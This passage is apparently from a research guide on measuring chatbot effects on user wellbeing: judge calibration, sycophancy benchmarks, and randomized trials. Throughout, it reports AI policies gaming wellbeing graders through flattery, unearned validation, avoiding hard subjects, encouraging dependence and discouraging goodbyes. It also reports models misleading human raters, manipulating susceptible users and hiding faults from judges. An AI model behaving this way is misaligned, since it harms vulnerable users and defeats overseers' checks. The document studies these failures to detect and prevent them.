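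In the first study, 161 raters read posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Each post came with four anonymous replies: the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Raters ranked both models' advice above the human comments. The gap widened when Kumar and colleagues asked raters to imagine the poster following the advice for several months. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on nearly every quality, although raters thought GPT-5 was a little less concerned with pleasing the poster.

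The second study, with 49 raters, suggests that length may have influenced such preferences. A language model edited the top-voted human comments, either on its own or following suggestions from the first study's raters. When it edited on its own, it expanded the comments from an average of 113 words to 317, and raters ranked these versions first for overall effectiveness. The versions that followed the first raters' suggestions averaged 120 words and ranked last, even though suggestions of this kind had made advice less flattering.

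These results are good evidence that models can write advice that people with relevant jobs prefer to popular human advice. They are much weaker evidence that the advice works, because nobody in either study followed it and raters could only imagine its long-term benefit. A developer could use similar raters to compare a defended policy with an undefended one, but if the undefended policy has learned in training to write long, polished answers, the raters may also reward length and polish.

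### Correcting a judge's flag rate

Experts can't read every conversation, but they can measure how often a judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge flags conversations in which the chatbot validates something harmful. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. If $\theta$ is the true rate of harmful validation, then

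$$\text{flagged rate} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta) \times (1-\text{specificity})$$

The first term counts harmful conversations that the judge catches, and the second counts false alarms. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. In an invented example, a judge flags 20% of the undefended policy's conversations and 12% of the defended policy's.

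| Policy (invented figures) | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 20% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 20% |
| Defended, if the judge's errors are unchanged | 12% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 9.3% |
| Defended, if training has cut sensitivity | 12% | 0.40 | 0.95 | 20% |

The defense has cut harmful validation by more than half if the judge's errors are the same for both policies, but it has achieved nothing if training has halved the judge's sensitivity. Such a drop in sensitivity could easily happen when the judge's flags lower the training reward. For example, the policy might stop telling a user that her family is against her, which the judge flags, and start telling her that she already knows whom she can trust, which the judge misses.

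Experts must therefore label conversations from each policy, including ones the judge did not flag. In the example, experts who checked only the defended policy's flagged conversations would find 62% of them harmful if the judge's sensitivity were still 0.80 and 67% if it had fallen to 0.40. The judge would look slightly better when it missed most of the harm. Among the unflagged conversations, 2% would be harmful in the first case and 14% in the second. In a random sample of 200 unflagged conversations, experts would expect to find about 4 harmful ones in the first case and about 27 in the second, a difference that is easy to see.

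A useful correction needs many labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that when a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 flags 30% of answers, about 200 human labels are needed to narrow the 95% confidence interval to a width of 10 percentage points. Those labels cover one policy, so comparing two would take roughly twice as many.

Rare harms are even harder to measure. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and warns that even an accurate detector of something so rare may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs in 0.15% of conversations, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. If the developer estimates the specificity as 0.951, the corrected rate is 0.28%, nearly double the true rate. A developer can learn more about rare faults from difficult test conversations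 designed to trigger them, although the results won't show how often the faults occur in ordinary use.

### Training can change the error rates

People's error rates can change as a model trains, just as a judge's can. Wen and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Training on human feedback made models no better at answering questions about long passages or writing programs, but people with a few minutes to check each answer accepted wrong ones more often, by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. The chatbot that Liang and colleagues later trained misled simulated shoppers in a similar way.

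In those tasks the researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure how much worse people had become at spotting errors. When judging wellbeing, a clinician may accept a harmful reply because it is persuasive, and nobody can look up the correct verdict. A developer can reduce this risk by giving clinicians more time and asking them to look for specific harms before forming an overall opinion.

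Experts may also find some models' answers harder to grade than others. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians, with 90 and 45 members, who graded the same medical answers. For the three models with the best agreement, the groups' verdicts matched poorly (a score below 0.6, where 1 is perfect) in 5.3–6.5% of cases. For Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the figure was over 28%. So a developer who measures agreement on one policy's answers can't assume it will be the same for another's.

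Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting a judge's scores with the same error rates for two models can put the wrong model ahead. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. After correction with shared error rates, Gemma was 33 points behind under one judge and 22 points behind under another, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The first judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09) but did much better with Qwen's (0.38).

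Measuring separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the estimate was still very uncertain. Under the first judge, the interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points. When a judge can barely detect a policy's faults, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so small errors in the labels cause large errors in the estimate. The developer should then use a better judge or rely on the expert labels alone.

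The judge can also change, because companies sometimes update their models without notice. Li (2026) proposes in *Who Drifted* that the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled answers. Since these answers never change, any systematic shift in their scores must come from the judge. The method detected a real switch between two Gemini models in all 60 runs. It cannot detect a policy that has learned to hide its faults from an unchanged judge, so a developer also needs fresh labels on the policy's latest outputs.

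### Combining a few expert labels with many judge scores

Prediction-powered inference is a way to correct a judge that works for scores as well as for flags. The judge scores all $n$ conversations in a large sample. Experts score a smaller random sample of $m$ conversations from the same policy, and the judge scores those too. If $J$ is the judge's score and $E$ is the experts', the corrected average is

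$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i \; - \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (J_j - E_j)$$

The first part is the judge's average, and the second is how much the judge overrates conversations compared with the experts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased for yes-or-no verdicts, however few labels there are.

In the running example, where the judge gave the undefended policy 8.7 and the defended one 8.1, this correction could show which policy the experts would score higher. But it only estimates the scores they would have given if they had read every conversation, so if they overrate the defended policy, the correction won't remove that error.

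How much the judge contributes depends on how closely its scores track the experts' scores. Suppose the judge scores 10,000 conversations from each policy and experts score 200 from each. Both kinds of score have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the difference between the judge's and experts' scores for the same conversation has a standard deviation of 1.5. Using both kinds of score, the 95% margin of error for the gap between the policies is about 0.30 points, compared with 0.39 from the expert scores alone. This is a modest gain, equivalent to having about 70% more expert labels.

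If the correlation between judge and experts falls below 0.5, this basic version is less precise than the expert labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ gives less weight to the judge when the judge is unreliable. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead, about 14 points, was too high.

Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate formula because it lets a developer reuse old labels even if harmful replies have become more or less common. Reuse works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and training against the judge is likely to change them. Expert labels may also be more useful on their own than for correcting a judge. On a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough for their correction to beat a simple average of the human labels. If a judge's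 sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% before their method can have an advantage.

A developer also has to repeat the calibration as the policy changes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes collecting new human ratings every two weeks on the latest checkpoints, using 200–300 prompts. With early checkpoints, raters cared most about whether an answer covered everything in the request. As the model improved, they cared less about coverage and more about focus. A judge calibrated only on the early answers would have kept rewarding extra material after raters had stopped wanting it.

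The first version of Beam's training peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. After the team had improved the judges and fixed several reward hacks, the calibrated judge predicted that people would prefer Beam to a rival model 56.5% of the time, and human raters did so 56.3% of the time. This is good evidence that recalibration can keep a judge close to human preferences. For wellbeing, though, the team would need to combine ratings differently. Five people rated each pair of answers, and the final label averaged the three ratings that agreed most, which could discard the rating of the only person who noticed early signs of mania in a conversation.

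### Trusted answers on a small share of prompts

Trusted labels can also be used in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics by asking an evaluator whether each answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to "Yes". In the main experiment, the model evaluated its own work, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly the same as with training on the true answers.

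With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct. Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators didn't prevent the collapse, but showing the evaluator the true answer for 10% of the prompts kept accuracy stable. With true answers for only 1%, accuracy declined slightly.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help, because it makes a large drop in probability outweigh many small gains. If an empty assurance raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, the policy gains about 0.1 points of reward. If the evaluator has the true answer and lowers the probability to 0.001, the policy loses 6.8 points. One such loss cancels about 70 gains, so even rare checks can have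 a large effect.

Wellbeing has no equivalent of these answers. A sum has the same correct answer no matter who writes the solution or how persuasive it is, so one answer key is enough to check every solution the policy produces, but an expert's label applies to only one conversation. If the policy later gives the same user a different reply, someone has to judge the new reply, and its effect may not be known for weeks.

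The closest substitute for the mathematics problems with known answers is a set of prompts on which almost all clinicians would reject certain replies, such as agreeing with a user that passing aircraft are stealing his thoughts. Adding these prompts to training could discourage those particular replies. But the mathematics problems looked like all the others, whereas a policy can often recognize a psychiatric crisis. It could learn to respond well to users in crisis and still flatter a user who wants to quit a job in anger.

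## Testing for known ways of gaming a wellbeing grader

If a developer worries that a policy will flatter a user who wants to quit a job in anger, they can test for flattery directly. "Did the chatbot praise the plan without asking about money?" is easier to answer than "Is the user better off?" Direct tests can also answer questions that a total score leaves open. In the running example, a panel preferred the defended policy, but that policy might only have replaced flattery with therapeutic phrases, which the developer could check by counting them.

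If the search finds no known bad behaviors, the developer has support for the defense, called negative evidence. Its value depends on which behaviors the developer looked for and how often the test would have detected them.

### Behaviors that could raise the score

| Behavior | Why a judge might reward it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and unearned validation | The rubric gives points for acknowledging feelings, and the user leaves pleased | Training has produced it |
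| Avoiding hard subjects | A user's mood drops when debt or drinking comes up, so a transcript without them looks calmer | Training has produced it in simulations |
| Stock therapeutic phrases and referrals | They satisfy criteria such as "shows empathy" or "suggests support", whatever the user's trouble | Training has produced it |
| Encouraging dependence | Trust in the chatbot and affection for it look like signs of good support | Common in released models under pressure, but not traced to a wellbeing judge |
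| Discouraging goodbyes | A longer conversation gives the chatbot more chances to lift the user's mood | Found in companion apps, but not traced to a wellbeing judge |
| Prompting users to say they feel better | The judge can't see the user's life and has to rely on what the user says | Conjecture |

The evidence is strongest for unearned validation. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models in the RLVER environment, where the reward is a simulated user's mood. In RLVER's standard mix, 24.6% of simulated users secretly hope to be told they are blameless. Zhang and colleagues varied this share from 0 to 50%. They then gave the trained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

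For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training, the model endorsed at-fault posters 3 to 4 percentage points more often. With no such users in training, the rate stayed close to the starting model's 34%. The increase was nearly the same for posters who asked to be told if they were wrong as for those who didn't. Kardia-R1, an emotional-support model trained with a rubric judge, endorsed 64% of at-fault posters who asked for honesty, compared with 30% for its starting model. The two models differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the increase.

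Williams and colleagues observed that policies trained on simulated users' ratings avoided hard subjects. The policies learned to leave out the negative consequences of things like drug use, because susceptible users gave higher ratings to responses that didn't mention them.

Using stock phrases is an older way to game a grader. In *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), chatbots trained on rewards such as sentiment became more polite, cheerful and supportive. The researchers measured this shift by counting phrases like "you're not alone" and "it will get better". *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows a hacked reply that combines a refusal to discuss self-harm with generic text about healthy coping mechanisms and a network of friends, family and professionals. Users sometimes need a referral, so a test has to check whether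 the referral fits the conversation.

For dependence, the evidence comes from models already in use. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user who felt unheard by her sister. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding, but when the user pressed the comparison, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". A judge might well reward that reply if the user seemed comforted, but nobody has shown that training with a judge caused the model to write it.

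The same caution applies to how chatbots respond to goodbyes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) collected 1,200 replies to farewell messages from six companion apps. Two coders identified six manipulative tactics, including implying that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot and ignoring the goodbye. These tactics may come from training on engagement, from instructions or from the fiction the apps imitate.

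A policy could earn a high final mood rating by helping a simulated user, but also by learning which questions make the user report an improvement. In a sample dialogue that Wang and colleagues published with RLVER, the simulated user says it would help to hear someone express belief in them, the policy does so, and the user ends with "I'm feeling way better". Nobody appears to have shown a policy learning to extract such statements.

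No list of known ways to game a grader is likely to be complete. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on this reward, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. Yet when they optimized the chatbot too strongly for this reward, it began adding lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye when there was no need. It would have done very well on a test of whether it discouraged goodbyes, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

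### How the tests work

The best-known test of flattery in personal advice is ELEPHANT, which Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Social Sycophancy*. They define social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's "face", the self-image that a person wants to maintain. ELEPHANT originally measured five behaviors:

- validating the user's emotions
- endorsing conduct that other people consider wrong
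- using indirect language
- suggesting ways to cope when the situation itself needs to change
- accepting a questionable premise

*Sweet Talkers* (2026) describes a later version with four dimensions.

ELEPHANT measures endorsement with posts from the same Reddit forum, using the top comment as the verdict. In one post, a visitor left bags of trash hanging from a tree because the park had no bins. The top commenter blamed the visitor, but GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up. On average, eight models did not criticize 42% of the posters judged at fault. For the other four behaviors, the test uses 3,027 open-ended questions that people have also answered. GPT-4o labels whether each answer, human or model, shows each behavior. Models validated emotions in 76% of answers, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, compared with 60% for people.

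Cheng and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels on 750 examples and found that they matched the majority of three annotators more than 83% of the time. They also found that the human preference datasets used to train reward models favor sycophantic replies, which helps explain why a judge might favor them too. They don't treat the human answers as correct, and a developer shouldn't either. Strangers on the internet are often brusque, so a chatbot that validated emotions only 22% of the time, as they did, might be worse for users.

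ImpactBench is much broader, with 809 metrics that each describe one behavior, 460 of them desirable and 349 harmful. A language model writes three scenarios per metric, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model plays the user for up to six turns and pressures the chatbot at planned moments, for example by rejecting its first answer. A judge then reads the conversation and decides whether the behavior occurred. Testing ten chatbots produced 48,540 conversations.

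The chatbots showed the desirable behavior in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. They avoided excessive flattery in 36.7% of conversations, encouragement of isolation in 23.3%, pet names in 13.3%, and invitations to come back or keep talking in 1.7%. Each of these last four rates is based on only 60 conversations across all ten chatbots, so 1.7% is a single conversation. The scenarios are stress tests, so the rates don't show how often these behaviors occur in ordinary use.

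To check the judge, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues recruited 19 outside experts. The majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of reviewed cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.667. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, 83.3% is two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The judge's 83.3% agreement with the expert majority is respectable, but the evidence for it is limited. The experts reviewed 162 conversations, and only 36 of those, covering four metrics, had more than one reviewer. If the 83.3% refers to those 36, the judge matched the majority in 30 of them, and the 95% interval is about 68% to 92%. Pairs of experts agreed 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the metric. A developer who cares about one behavior, such as discouraging users from saying goodbye, therefore needs to check the judge on that behavior.

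Tests for delusions need users whose beliefs grow stranger over time. Some researchers write these users from scratch. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses 16 cases of 12 turns each, in which the user states the delusion openly or only implies it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) combines a vulnerability with an aim. One example is a fearful user who keeps asking for assurance that nobody is watching but avoids discussing the evidence.

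*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real conversations. Eighteen people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots supplied their transcripts, from which the researchers selected 589 stretches of up to about 20 messages. The model under test writes a new reply to each user message, given the original transcript up to that point, so every model gets the same history. A judge scores each reply from 0 to 10 for behaviors such as endorsing a delusion, and a separate cutoff for each behavior turns the score into a yes or no. These verdicts matched human labels 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.566.

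GPT-5.4 showed delusional behavior in 15.6% of replies, compared with 86.2% for the original chatbots. That comparison overstates the improvement because the researchers had picked stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, it showed delusional behavior in 50.3% of replies, although it had written most of the original ones. A developer should therefore compare the defended policy with the undefended one on the same histories, not with the original replies. The length of the history also matters, since the model's rate of failure to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when it was given an additional 350 earlier messages.

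Reliance on a chatbot may show more clearly in what the user writes. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined 114 conversations from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. At least one sign of emotional overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages, so a test that samples single messages would miss most affected conversations. Open models detected 12 of the 14 signs satisfactorily.

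Yes-or-no scoring works poorly for replies that do two conflicting things. A grader in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) noted that GPT-5 had redirected a user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. The judge's instructions need a rule for such replies before scoring begins, or the defended policy's score will depend on how the judge interprets each one.

### What a clean result means

Suppose a developer tests 300 conversations and finds no case of a listed behavior. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

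$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%$$

The 1.0% upper bound assumes that the detector catches every case. If it catches only 60%, the bound applies only to the cases it would catch, and the true rate could be as high as 1.0%/0.6, or about 1.7%. For a chatbot with a million conversations a day, that could mean up to about 17,000 cases a day.

The calculation also treats the 300 conversations as independent. If they consist of 30 scenarios run ten times each, and the policy behaves the same way in every run of a scenario, the developer effectively has 30 trials. The bound is then 9.5%, even with a perfect detector.

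The bound is also an average over all users, so it can hide a high rate of manipulation in a small group. If 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if all six conversations are clean, the policy could still manipulate up to 39% of susceptible users. To lower that bound to 1%, the developer would need clean conversations with 300 susceptible users.

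These figures cover only the behaviors that someone listed. The developer who found no discouraged goodbyes in 300 conversations would still not know whether those conversations contained needless goodbyes.

Judging a defense requires results from the undefended policy as well as the defended one. If neither policy shows any cases of the behavior, the test gives no evidence about the defense. If the undefended policy shows 15 cases in 300 and the defended policy shows none, the defense has probably reduced that behavior. Even then, the result applies only to the model tested, and the same defense may fail in another training run. When Zhang and colleagues penalized unearned endorsement during training, one version of the penalty worked in one run, partly worked in a second and failed in a third.

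### Harmful models that passed their tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the clearest public example. The flattering model passed because no release test measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but their hands-on testing did not explicitly check for it. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but had not made that research part of the release process. Each change in the update looked beneficial when tested alone. Testing the parts of a defense one at a time could likewise miss problems that appear only when they are combined.

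OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over qualitative concerns even when metrics look good. That commitment may matter more, because the next problem probably won't be sycophancy.

Williams and colleagues showed in 2024 that a sycophancy test isn't enough. They ran two standard sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark on their manipulative models. The scores often didn't change, even when every simulated user in training had been susceptible. When only 2% had been, the therapy model scored no differently from the starting model. The benchmarks probably lacked the background cues the models used to identify susceptible users. The models' written reasoning was more revealing. It nearly always contained a justification of the harmful advice as good for the user, but quite often also signs of a willingness to manipulate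 or deceive the user. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

Those experiments used small models that are now old, but in November 2026 Zhang and colleagues found that standard tests were still no better at detecting the harm, though its pattern was different. In their main experiments, the policy couldn't see which users wanted validation, and it became more likely to endorse everyone. When they stated the user's goal during training, the policy mostly endorsed the users who wanted validation and became more critical of the rest. A test therefore needs to include ordinary users as well as users who reveal a weakness.

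### Planting hacks to measure the detector

The developer can get the 60% figure for a detector's power by planting known hacks and counting how many the test finds. The quick way is to take 100 ordinary conversations and rewrite the chatbot's replies so that, for example, they make the user feel guilty for leaving. The developer mixes these with unaltered conversations and runs the test without marking which are which. If it catches 60 of the 100, the 95% interval for its power is roughly 50% to 69%. Using the lower end raises the bound from 1.7% to about 2%.

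Hand-written hacks are probably more obvious than learned ones, so this method is likely to overstate the detector's power. A better method is to train a policy to have the fault, as the CHERRL experiments did by adding a bonus for features such as self-praise. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is similar because they controlled how many users rewarded validation. The table shows how four measures responded in the models trained with such users, mostly versions of Qwen.

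| Measure | Result after training |
|---|---|
| Endorsement of at-fault posters | Up 6 to 25 points |
| ELEPHANT's emotional validation measure | Between 8.4 points lower and 1.8 higher |
| SycophancyEval (agreement with users' stated views) | Within about 4 points of the starting model |
| EQ-Bench 3 (emotional intelligence) | Scores of 48 to 58, against 50.3 before training, unrelated to the share of validation-seekers |

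A clean result on any of the last three would not have been evidence that this hack was absent. ELEPHANT's validation measure missed the hack because it counts most warm replies as validating, even those that also tell the poster what they did wrong. The endorsement measure is the one to use here, and ELEPHANT includes a similar one.

### Keeping tests out of training and looking for new behaviors

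A test loses its value once the policy has trained on it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that developers could feed failures on dependence or autonomy back into training. That may well improve the chatbot, but the developer then needs different scenarios, and preferably a different judge, to check whether it did. A developer who chooses the best of 20 defenses by their flattery scores also needs them. Public tests are especially at risk because they may end up in a future model's training data unintentionally. The conversations in DelusionEval, for example, are available for download.

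Models may also detect that they are being tested. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues took precautions, such as scanning conversations for leaked instructions, but could not rule this out. Tests that use real users' private histories should be harder to detect than tests in which a simulated user applies pressure at set points.

An easy way to find unlisted behaviors is to compare the trained policy's replies with the starting model's and list the phrases that have become more common. "Bye! Sending Love!" would have been near the top of that list. Testers who talk to the model freely are also useful, and even their vague complaints deserve follow-up. Some of OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about the April update, and their unease was more accurate than any of the company's metrics.

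If two teams search separately for ways in which the policy games the judge, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many remain to be found. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. Suppose one team finds 8, the other finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found, so it may have found about half of everything, which suggests a total of 20. The teams have found 14 between them, leaving about 6. The number remaining is probably higher, since both teams will tend to find the obvious behaviors.

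Testers have to keep looking for new hacks after each fix. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, the researchers filtered out some simple hacks, such as repeating recent lines of the conversation, and added a reward to control length. The models then found other hacks.

### Testing for overcorrection

A defense can pass every test for flattery by making the chatbot cold. Anderson and colleagues point out that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming, and again when it became cold. Developers therefore also need test cases in which warmth, agreement or continued conversation is the right response.

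Such cases can draw on *Who's in Charge?* (2026), whose instructions for identifying dependency list things that do not count, including gratitude, very long conversations on complex tasks, and calling the chatbot a friend while life otherwise goes on normally. A defended policy that answers a thank-you with a warning about overreliance has overcorrected. Some of ImpactBench's reviewers similarly questioned whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful.

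For disagreement, the test needs people who are in the right as well as people who are in the wrong. Let $H$ be the share of not-at-fault posters whom the policy endorses and $F$ the share of at-fault posters whom it endorses. Zhang and colleagues use two measures from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. $d'$ measures how well the policy distinguishes the two groups, and $c$ measures its bias against endorsing anyone. The first row below uses the rates Zhang and colleagues report for their starting model, and the other two rows use invented rates.

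| Policy | Not at fault, endorsed | At fault, endorsed | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Trained to validate | 74% | 47% | 0.72 | −0.28 |
| Overcorrected | 45% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.48 |

A test with only at-fault posters would rank the overcorrected policy first, since it endorses 20% of them. But that policy also withholds support from more than half of the people who did nothing wrong, and it is hardly better than the starting model at telling the two groups apart. In the actual experiment, training with more validation-seeking users lowered $c$ and left $d'$ the same or slightly higher. A defense that undoes this damage should raise $c$ again without lowering $d'$.

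How far to bring it up is less clear. The three policies distinguish right from wrong about equally well, so the choice among them depends on whether unearned reassurance or unearned criticism harms people more, which counting endorsements cannot show.

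## What trials with people have found about chatbots and wellbeing

A randomized trial could show whether unearned reassurance or unearned criticism harms people more. Researchers randomly assign each person a version of a chatbot, so the groups start out alike on average. If the groups end up differing by more than chance would explain, the version caused the difference.

Several trials have followed chatbot users for days or weeks. Some of those described below compared versions of one model, and most recorded both what people thought of the conversations and how they were doing afterwards. They can therefore show whether the version that looked better in conversation also did people more good, although none of them tested a defense against reward hacking.

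### Flattering, neutral and challenging versions

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how a single conversation with a flattering chatbot affects people. In one experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or did not. On 7-point scales, people who used the affirming version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. Yet they rated its answers 0.46 points higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In an expanded paper published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people and the same effect on willingness to repair relationships.

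These outcomes are intentions people stated minutes after a conversation, so they don't show whether anyone apologized. The conflicts resembled cases where Reddit readers had blamed the writer, but some participants may have had nothing to apologize for.

The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. In the other 2025 experiment, 804 people read about a hypothetical conflict, followed by either a flattering reply or one that sided with the crowd against the user. The two groups' ratings of how right the user was differed by twice as much, 2.07 points. Some of that difference may come from the criticism in one reply rather than the flattery in the other.

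Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

Ibrahim and colleagues' main trial lasted three weeks and included 1,364 US adults. One group used a chatbot instructed to support the user's views, and another used one that pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning. A third used a neutral chatbot, whose replies went through the model a second time to remove validating language. All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o. The fourth group had no chatbot. People in the other three groups each had 12 conversations about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose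 situations in which the user might be doing something unwise, so that uncritical support could do real harm.

Users of the sycophantic version rated their conversations higher on almost every measure than users of the other two versions did. They felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and had stronger intentions to act on the advice. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

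People saw no matching gain outside the conversations. The three versions did not differ in their effect on emotional wellbeing. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one had no detectable effect on how understood people felt by others or on their intellectual humility. Its users were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much people's scores typically vary). They spent no less time with other people.

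Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot leads people to expect more from friends and family. Users of the neutral version felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the chatbot, while the gap for users of the sycophantic version was only 0.13 points. In a statistical analysis, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the trial randomized which version people used, not how understood they felt, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the difference in satisfaction.

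Even that difference calls for some caution, because the team had planned to measure social satisfaction only as one of many exploratory outcomes. The group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, and the reported comparison is between the sycophantic and neutral versions, so the sycophantic version may have lowered satisfaction or the neutral one may have raised it. Either way, a developer choosing between the two would have the same reason to prefer the neutral one.

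Users would probably choose differently. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

### Liking, wanting and benefit

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. They trained a direction $v$ in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, that corresponds to this behavior. It includes jokes, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the user. They then shifted the model's activity $h$ by a chosen amount:

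$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$$

The trial used five values of $\lambda$, from −1 (cold and formal) to 1 (strongly relationship-seeking), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. Setting $\lambda$ gives finer control than written instructions, and users can't easily change the model's assigned manner through conversation.

The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to their version of the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones.

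| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Mood right after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
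| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | 0.04 SD (interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

The emotional health measure combines established questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and the social health measure covers loneliness and social connection. The narrow interval for emotional health makes an average effect larger than about 0.05 SD unlikely in either direction. It doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people, because if 2% of users lost a full standard deviation, the average would fall by only 0.02 SD.

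The relationship-seeking versions' lead in engagement ratings also shrank with time, from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth. People had tired a little of these versions and grown to like the cold ones more. A developer who collected ratings only after a first conversation, as is common in training, would have overestimated the later lead almost threefold.

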